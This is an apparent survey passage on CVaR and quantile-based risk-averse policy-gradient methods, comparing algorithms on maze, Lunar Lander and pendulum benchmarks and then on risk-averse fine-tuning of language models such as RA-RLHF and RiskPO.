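CVaR-PG failed in the maze, where its gradient was zero most of the time. In Lunar Lander, the mixture earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed more often on the left, away from the noise. Its risk-neutral part favored neither side when tested alone, so the tendency to land on the left came from the adjustable part and the weight.

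On HalfCheetah and Ant, the CVaR-PG agents stayed near their starting point, while the mixture moved away from the noisy region. Luo and colleagues call this a pioneering result for CVaR training. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of a stronger learning algorithm, because implicit Q-learning has critics and a large store of past data, which CVaR-PG lacks. Luo and colleagues considered a plain policy gradient too weak for these two robots even in risk-neutral training, and used a more advanced method for the risk-neutral comparison.

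In the driving task, with alpha = 0.05 and 80 episodes per update, the mixture and CeSoR both had a better average and CVaR than CVaR-PG. CeSoR learned fastest and did slightly better than the mixture, but it can choose how the leading car behaves. Adding soft risk to the mixture sped up early learning but didn't improve the final average. Adding all of CeSoR brought the mixture to about CeSoR's level.

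### When the two policies conflict

The mixture should work best when the risk-neutral and CVaR-optimal policies choose the same actions in most states. *Return Capping* argues that one can't generally assume this. It tests the mixture on its own version of Lunar Lander, where the two policies conflict because landing on the right earns a bonus that averages 70 points. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

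The formula can represent the better policy, because setting w to 1 removes the risk-neutral part entirely, but this is hard to learn. In the maze, the agent has to override the risk-neutral policy in about one state, so a weight of 0.95 there keeps it on the safe path in 95% of episodes. If it must do so in ten states in a row, and one wrong action spoils the attempt, each weight has to be about 0.995 for the same success rate.

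The score on w also shrinks when w is close to 0. In the earlier example with four moves, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the score after a move to the right 40 times smaller. An agent that relies on the risk-neutral policy will therefore be slow to abandon it.

However, the Lunar Lander test may have been harder than necessary because it gave the mixture a pre-trained risk-neutral policy. Luo and colleagues had already found that this works poorly with neural networks. They trained a risk-neutral policy for 3,000 episodes, froze it and then trained the rest of the mixture. The agent landed on the left less reliably than it should have, even without the 70-point bonus. They suggest that a pre-trained policy has mostly been trained on states along the route it takes, and may choose badly around the safer one. The usual version keeps training πn on episodes from the mixture, so its data include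 the states that the cautious agent visits.

### A recursion for quantiles

The method of Luo and Delage does not need a risk-neutral policy. Because CVaR is the average of the quantiles below alpha, the objective can take the following form, where q(u) is the u-quantile of the return:

(1 − omega) × CVaR + omega × E[ q(u) ], with u uniform between 0 and alpha

The two terms are equal for any policy, so their weighted average is still CVaR, whatever the value of omega. The second term is useful because it suggests a different way to estimate the gradient.

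Let Z(s, u) be the u-quantile of the return still to come from state s. If the policy is fixed and there is no discounting, Z satisfies

Z(s, u) = the u-quantile of r + Z(s', u')

where r is the next reward, s' is the next state, and u' is a random number between 0 and 1. Reading off the quantile at a random level produces a random draw from the distribution, so Z(s', u') stands in for the rest of the episode. The learner can then improve its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to end.

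*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a method for finding the best policy for a chosen quantile. Its recursion picks the best action in the next state separately for each level u'. It can learn from samples, whereas earlier recursions needed the environment's transition probabilities. The paper proves convergence for problems with few enough states to list.

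For a fixed policy, the learner can apply quantile regression to every transition, meaning every step from one state to the next:

Z(s, u) ← Z(s, u) + step size × (u − 1[ r + Z(s', u') < Z(s, u) ])

At u = 0.05, the estimate rises by 0.05 of a step when the new value is above it and falls by 0.95 of a step when the new value is below it. These changes balance when 5% of the values are below the estimate, which is the definition of the quantile. Transitions from good episodes are as useful here as those from bad ones. However, if returns are discrete, a range of values can satisfy the definition. Hau and colleagues warn that the regression may then underestimate the quantile, and they use upper and lower bounds to deal with this. Luo and Delage assume continuous returns.

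CVaR has no such recursion in the original states, but it has one if the learner also keeps track of the reward so far. The quantile recursion needs an extra input too, the level. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) spread the CVaR recursion's reward over the steps instead of giving it all at the end, and proved that the resulting recursion has a single, correct solution among all bounded value functions. Without discounting, their rewards are the same as the adjusted rewards in return capping. One run of their method finds good policies for every risk level.

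### One policy for many quantiles

The best policy for a quantile can be a bad one for CVaR. Suppose an episode leads to state A or state B with equal probability. State B always returns 5. In A, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble, with a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 10. These are the results for the whole episode at alpha = 0.1:

| Choice in state A | 10% quantile | CVaR |
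|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 5 | −2.5 |

Gambling has the better 10% quantile because only 5% of all episodes end in a loss, and the size of that loss doesn't affect this quantile. At levels below 0.05, taking 0 has the better quantile. Choosing the best action separately for each level would therefore not maximise CVaR, which averages all these quantiles under one policy.

Luo and Delage train a single policy that depends only on the current state. Neural networks can learn such a policy more easily than one that needs the right level as an input at every step. But as with most policy gradient methods for CVaR, the policy can't respond to how much the agent has already won or lost.

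### Tracking the level

The algorithm uses the level to train the policy, but the policy itself does not use it. For each episode, the algorithm draws a starting level between 0 and alpha and uses the critic's quantile at that level as a target. After every reward, it subtracts the reward from the target to get the return still needed. The new level is the lowest u at which Z(s', u) reaches that amount. If the critic is accurate and returns are continuous, the level is the probability that the episode will finish below its original target.

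Suppose an agent follows the short path in the Guarded Maze and starts at level 0.05, where the target is −34. If it loses 83 points in its first three steps because of a toll, it would need another 49 points to reach the target, but it can get at most about 13, so the level jumps to 1. If it meets no guard, it is almost certain to finish above −34, and the level falls to 0.

In its simplest form, the update multiplies each action's score by the fall in the level. Entering the guarded zone gets a weight of −0.95 if the toll is large enough to make the episode miss the target, and +0.05 otherwise. These weights average to zero because 5% of episodes miss the target. If the agent turns onto the long path and then reaches the goal, the level falls from 0.05 to 0 and the turn gets a weight of +0.05. The update therefore reinforces a successful detour directly, whereas CVaR-PG would give that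 episode a weight of zero. The update also gives roughly no weight to moves after a toll, when the outcome is already clear.

In practice, the advantage of an action combines predictions over one step, two steps and so on, with less weight on the longer ones. The critic stores ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. It predicts the lowest one directly and adds a positive amount to get each next one, which keeps them in order. With so few levels, any starting level between 0 and 0.1 rounds to 0.05, so at alpha = 0.1 the average over quantiles is just one quantile.

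### The combined update

For each batch, the algorithm calculates the CVaR-PG gradient g1 and the quantile gradient g2, and moves the policy in the direction of

(1 − omega) × g1 + omega × g2

Although the two terms of the objective are equal, g2 is not an exact CVaR gradient. It leaves out the density of returns, which appears in the denominator of the true quantile gradient. For one quantile, this omission changes only the step size. When the algorithm averages over several quantile levels, it also changes the weight each level gets.

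As a result, the simplest form of g2 depends on an episode's rank and not on how bad its return is. In the earlier batch of ten episodes with alpha = 0.3, the two worst returned −40 and −22, and CVaR-PG gave them weights of −10 and −4. The worst episode is below the quantile at two thirds of the levels between 0 and 0.3, and the second-worst at one third, so g2 penalises them in the ratio of 2 to 1. If the worst return were −400, its CVaR-PG weight would be −130, but its rank, and therefore its g2 penalty, would be the same. This makes g2 less noisy but also less sensitive to extremely bad returns.

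Ranking probably also explains how the method handles a flat tail. An exact quantile term would be as flat as CVaR, since the two are equal there. But the critic's estimates are never exact, and its quantiles never tie. A failed episode that falls even slightly short of the estimated target counts as a complete miss. Errors in the critic can therefore push the policy away from failure at full strength, while the CVaR-PG weights stay at or near zero.

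Setting omega to 0.5 does not give the two gradients equal influence. With 20 episodes and alpha = 0.1, only the worst episode affects g1. If it is 20 points below the second-worst, its weight in g1 is −10. The weights in g2 are at most 0.05 in size, since they are at most 1 before being divided by the 20 episodes. The quantile part probably matters most when the tail is flat and g1 is zero.

### What is proved and what is not

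Luo and Delage prove that their recursion converges for a smoothed version of the quantile loss. For a policy that takes the level as an input, they also prove that exact updates with a small enough step never lower the value at any level. The result covers softmax policies with finitely many actions.

Less has been proved about the single policy that the method trains. If a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for a quantile, and the critic already describes that policy, then the policy also maximises the objective behind g2. It is an open question whether training reaches such a policy from an arbitrary starting policy and critic.

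If omega falls to zero during training, the method becomes plain CVaR-PG and has the same convergence guarantee. The quantile term then affects only the starting point of this last phase. Omega reached zero in two of the three test environments. In Lunar Lander, it was 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then fell steadily to zero, and in Inverted Pendulum it dropped to zero after 25%. In the maze it stayed at 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

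### The 2026 comparison

Luo and Delage compared their method with CVaR-PG, return capping, the mixture policy and the predictive method of Kim and Min. They ran each method ten times with 20 episodes per update. The risk level was 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other two environments.

| Method | Maze | Lunar Lander | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-PG | Failed | Slower than return capping | Slow, but avoided the noise |
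| Predictive CVaR | Improved at first, then failed | Failed | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the safe path | High return, but too many right landings | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than CVaR-PG | Faster than CVaR-PG, slower than the rest |
| CVaR with quantiles | Quickly learned the safe path | Highest CVaR, almost always landed left | High return and avoided the noise |

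The quantile method was the only one that did well in all three environments. The researchers left the mixture out of the maze because it would have started with the optimal risk-neutral policy there. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment's randomness. The comparison therefore does not show whether the quantile method could match CeSoR in a simulator that allows such control.

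The settings also differed from those in the earlier papers, so Luo and Delage warn that their results may differ from the published ones. To make the comparison fairer, they used each batch for only one policy update, except in the offline part of the mixture. *Return Capping* had made several passes over each batch in some environments, and Luo and colleagues had used 30 or 50 episodes per update in these three environments.

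Return capping was probably at a disadvantage in the maze. Luo and Delage fixed its cap at the ideal value of 0 instead of using a moving average, but a much lower minimum cap had worked best in the original maze experiments. Their comparison therefore shows that the quantile method beats return capping with an ideal cap, but not that it beats the version that worked best in mazes.

### Weak benchmarks

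In most of these tests, a cautious policy gives up little or no average return. In Lunar Lander, the noise on the right has a mean of zero, so landing on the left can be best for both the average return and CVaR. *Return Capping* added the 70 points to make these two objectives conflict. Luo and Delage went back to noise with a mean of zero, so their comparison does not show whether the quantile method would still learn the cautious policy if a riskier one had a higher average return.

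Inverted Pendulum has the same weakness. The agent earns one point per step for up to 300 steps, and the noise in the risky region has a standard deviation of 10 per step. An agent that spent a whole episode there would still average 300 points, but its CVaR at alpha = 0.2 would be only about 58. Staying out of the region raises CVaR by about 240 points without lowering the average.

The maze involves only a small trade-off, since the safe path is two steps longer than the short one. In the discrete maze of *Return Capping*, it is eight steps longer. That paper points out that a small difference makes an agent less likely to get stuck on the risk-neutral route.

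Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah and Ant, the two environments where the mixture's advantage over CVaR-PG had been clearest. They observed that agents there can earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which makes it hard to say what would count as risk-averse behaviour. An agent that hardly moves also stays out of the noisy region, so avoiding the noise is weak evidence that it has learned to manage risk. They describe designing environments with clear and practically relevant risks as a research problem in its own right.

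## Tail objectives in language-model fine-tuning

A language model that answers politely almost every time may still occasionally produce abuse, and a good average score can hide this.

In language-model fine-tuning, an episode is one response to one prompt. The state is the text so far, and each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action, so the score is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. The return is usually a single reward given at the end of the response. It comes either from a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or from a program that checks the answer.

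The prompt is the context here, because it comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's actions. The model can read its context, whereas the agent in the Guarded Maze can't see whether there is a guard. Once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness left is in the model's own choice of tokens, so a bad response is never the kind of bad luck the agent has when a guard charges it a toll.

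### Rewards of 0 or 1

When a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), the tail barrier takes its plainest form. If a fraction f of answers are wrong, then

- CVaR = 0, if f is at least alpha
- CVaR = 1 − f/alpha, if f is below alpha

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and alpha is 0.1. The worst 10% of answers are all wrong, so both the quantile q and the CVaR are 0. A wrong answer has weight R − q = 0, and a right answer is outside the tail, so the gradient is zero. The success rate could rise to 90% without changing the CVaR. In a batch of 20 answers, CVaR-PG makes a nonzero update only if exactly one answer is wrong, which happens about once in 2,000 batches. Tamar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming continuous returns.

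Ordinary training can also lose its gradient. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for checkable answers, samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every difference is zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the questions where this keeps happening the "dead zone". With a 60% success rate and ten answers per question, all ten are wrong about once in 10,000 groups. Sampling more answers helps even on a hard question, as long as the success rate is above zero. With CVaR, more samples make a zero gradient estimate more likely, because the objective itself is flat.

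The problem comes from discarding the answers above the quantile, not from subtracting the quantile itself. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) subtracts a quantile of the group's rewards where GRPO subtracts their average, but it keeps the answers above the quantile. In the example, the 0.1-quantile is 0, so wrong answers get zero weight and right answers get positive weight. CVaR-PG also subtracts 0 but then discards the right answers, which leaves only answers with zero weight.

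### Scoring questions in groups

One way to break the ties is to add up the results of several questions. If the model answers five questions, each with a 60% chance of success, the totals are distributed as follows:

| Correct answers | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.922 |
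| 5 | 0.078 | 1 |

The probability of at most one success is 0.087, just under 0.1, so the 0.1-quantile is now 2. The tail contains totals of 0, 1 and 2, and the CVaR is (0.077 × 1 + 0.013 × 2)/0.1, or about 1.03. Raising the success rate by one percentage point raises the CVaR by about 0.09, so the objective is no longer flat. The barrier returns only if all five answers are wrong in at least 10% of groups, which requires a failure rate of at least 63%, compared with 10% without grouping.

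Grouping makes the feedback coarser because all five answers share one weight, so a correct answer grouped with four failures is penalised along with them. This evens out over many groups if the other four results are independent of that answer, but it adds noise. Grouping also changes the objective from the worst single answers to the worst sets of five.

### Worst prompts or worst responses

A tail of responses can mean three different things. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the others, while model B fails on one response in ten whatever the prompt. At alpha = 0.2, their CVaRs are:

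| Where the tail is taken | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Over all pairs of prompt and response | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over the responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Over prompts, using each prompt's average reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The second version gives little penalty to a model that consistently fails on a few prompts, and the third gives little penalty to one that fails at random. Published methods use different versions, so their CVaR figures do not all measure the same thing.

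### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies soft risk to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its method, RA-RLHF, samples one response to each prompt in a batch, ranks the responses by return and trains on the lowest, so the tail covers prompts and responses together. It uses the whole batch for a set number of updates, then steadily shrinks the selected share to alpha, so good responses contribute early in training and drop out later. The model has also already had supervised training on positive examples, so it does not start from a policy that always fails.

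The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. In the other two, based on the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets, it had to continue a text without being toxic. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, and one used GPT-J, with 6 billion. The table shows the average reward on the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000:

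| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The toxicity results are the most reliable, with standard deviations below 0.1 over three training runs, compared with 0.37 and 0.51 for film reviews with GPT-2. The GPT-J result comes from a single run. The "worst prompts" were those that scored worst before the model had written anything, so the test measures how the model handles hard prompts, not the CVaR of its responses.

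RA-RLHF made the model less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed sample of good text is under the model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews. Lowering alpha from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts, not just on the hard ones. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF directly optimises the average. Both methods penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, but RA-RLHF adjusts the strength of that penalty using only the selected responses. Some of its gain may therefore come from drifting further, which would also fit its higher perplexity.

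RA-RLHF trains both its policy and its critic only on the selected responses, so it has the same kind of bias as CVaR-PPO. If selection depended only on the prompt, there would be no bias, because the model does not affect which prompts it receives. The more selection depends on what the model generates, the larger the bias can be.

### One model for many risk levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the tail over the responses to each prompt and average the resulting CVaRs over prompts. The model receives alpha as an input, so a user can choose the risk level after training. A second network learns the threshold y in the Rockafellar–Uryasev form for each prompt and risk level. A response with return G gets the weight

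y − (y − G)^+ / alpha

All responses above the threshold stay in the update with the same weight, y. This update is the capped form of the CVaR gradient with (1 − alpha) × y as its baseline, so these responses affect the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected direction.

The gradient also needs a term that did not arise in the maze, because the return G includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model and so depends directly on theta. This term averages to zero in risk-neutral training but generally not over the tail alone, so Liu and colleagues subtract a correction from the weight of each response below the threshold.

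They trained a 70-million-parameter model at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at levels in between. The table gives CVaRs for two of the three tasks, and higher values are better. The safety scores are negative harm costs, and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

| Method | Safety, alpha = 0.2 | Safety, alpha = 0.8 | Reviews, alpha = 0.2 | Reviews, alpha = 0.8 |
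|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each level, with about 1% more parameters. On reviews, training at alpha = 0.1 improved the tail but lowered the broad average somewhat, although standard deviations of around 0.25 across five runs make these figures uncertain. On safety, the model trained at 0.1 did better even at alpha = 0.8, so there was no such trade-off.

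The separate models that Liu and colleagues trained with their own gradient beat the corresponding RA-RLHF models in most cases. The researchers suggest RA-RLHF's hard selection of the tail is less effective. However, RA-RLHF as originally published ranks responses across the whole batch, so a difference in which responses each method draws the tail from may also have contributed. The main scores come from automatic reward and cost models, and the researchers say human evaluation is still needed. They also offer no rule for choosing alpha.

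### RiskPO and bundles of questions

The two methods above use graded rewards, where exact ties are rare. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains on mathematics and programming problems with rewards of 0 or 1, and avoids ties by scoring questions in bundles of five. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the algorithm shuffles them into ten bundles, each with one answer to each of the five questions. It then takes the tail over bundle scores, so the tail mixes prompts and responses.

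The objective gives a weight of 1.5 to the worst 20% of bundles, 1 to the next 60%, and 0 to the best 20%. This can be rewritten as

0.8 × (CVaR at level 0.8) + 0.1 × (CVaR at level 0.2)

so most of it is a mild form of CVaR that leaves out only the best fifth. In the example with a 60% success rate, the 0.2-quantile is 2 and the 0.8-quantile is 4. Bundles with four or five correct answers then have a weight of zero. The others have weights of −1, −2, −3.5 and −5 as the number of correct answers falls from three to zero. Like CVaR-PG, RiskPO never reinforces a good bundle directly, but here about two thirds of all bundles affect the update.

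Ren and colleagues used RiskPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on six sets of hard mathematics problems. It solved 46.65% on average, compared with 40.41% for a model trained with GRPO and 43.87% for one trained with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The largest gains were on two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which have only 30 problems each. The RiskPO model solved ten problems in each, and the DAPO model solved nine in one and eight in the other. Without these two sets, the lead over DAPO falls from 2.8 points to 1.7.

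On easier problems, the researchers also varied the parts of the method:

| Method | Average accuracy on two easier sets |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.55% |
| DAPO | 67.75% |
| RiskPO, single questions | 65.80% |
| RiskPO, bundles of five, no extra weight on the worst 20% | 67.20% |
| RiskPO, bundles of five | 68.25% |
| RiskPO, bundles of ten | 66.65% |

Without bundles, RiskPO did worse than GRPO. Ren and colleagues attribute this to unstable quantile estimates, but tied scores would also hurt. With single questions and a 60% success rate, the 0.2-quantile is 0, so the extra weight on the worst 20% has no effect. The rest of the objective still provides a gradient unless more than 80% of answers are wrong. Bundles of ten probably did worse because too many answers share one weight.

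Ren and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to leave out the best bundles. When training keeps reinforcing answers to which the model already assigns high probability, the model becomes overconfident and stops trying others. They prove that, under an assumption about how confidence varies with reward, their objective reinforces such answers less than the ordinary average does. In their experiments, the variety of answers (measured by entropy) collapsed early under GRPO but stayed higher under RiskPO. A reversed version that favoured the best bundles also lost variety quickly. It was ahead for the first 50 updates, but then improved only from 52% to 54% on one set, while RiskPO improved from 52% to 56%.

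### Questions the model never solves

RiskPO gives nonzero weights to answers even when the model gets a question wrong every time, and Ren and colleagues present this as a stronger signal on hard problems. But when every answer to a question is wrong, their weights differ only because of the other questions in the bundles, not because some answers were closer to being right. The score averages to zero for each question, so the expected update for that question is zero. Making the wrong answers sampled so far less likely may still lead the model to try others.

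*Max Out GRPO Signal* instead gives the model the first part of a correct solution, which raises the success rate until some answers differ. The paper's ordinary GRPO model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on only about 35% of the hard problems. Starting from partial solutions made a substantial share of the unsolved training problems learnable. This method makes contexts easier, whereas CeSoR uses cross-entropy sampling to make them harder.

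### Softer weights and searching for bad outputs

A smooth risk measure avoids the barrier without bundles. *TAP* (2026) adapts entropic risk for safety training. Entropic risk gives each response to a prompt a weight proportional to exp(beta × reward), with a negative beta, so the worst responses get the most weight but good ones keep some. With rewards of 0 or 1, ten responses, six successes and beta = −2, each failure has a weight of about 0.21 and each success about 0.03. The entropic risk rises with every improvement in the success rate, even where CVaR would stay at zero. In this example, it is 0.37 at a success rate of 60% and 0.46 at 70%.

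*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into groups, for example by current difficulty, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses, rather than to individual answers. A prompt's loss is the average over all its answers, so correct answers still count and single failures do not create a flat tail.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of safety costs by requiring the fine-tuned model's costs to be no higher than a reference model's at every quantile. This covers the tail without the need to choose a single alpha. The paper reports fewer safety violations than training that limits only the average cost, with similar helpfulness.

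All these methods need samples of bad responses to learn from. In language-model fine-tuning, the prompt is the whole context, so CeSoR's sampler could help only by choosing harder prompts. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead trains a second sampler to produce low-reward responses, because the model being fine-tuned may rarely produce them.
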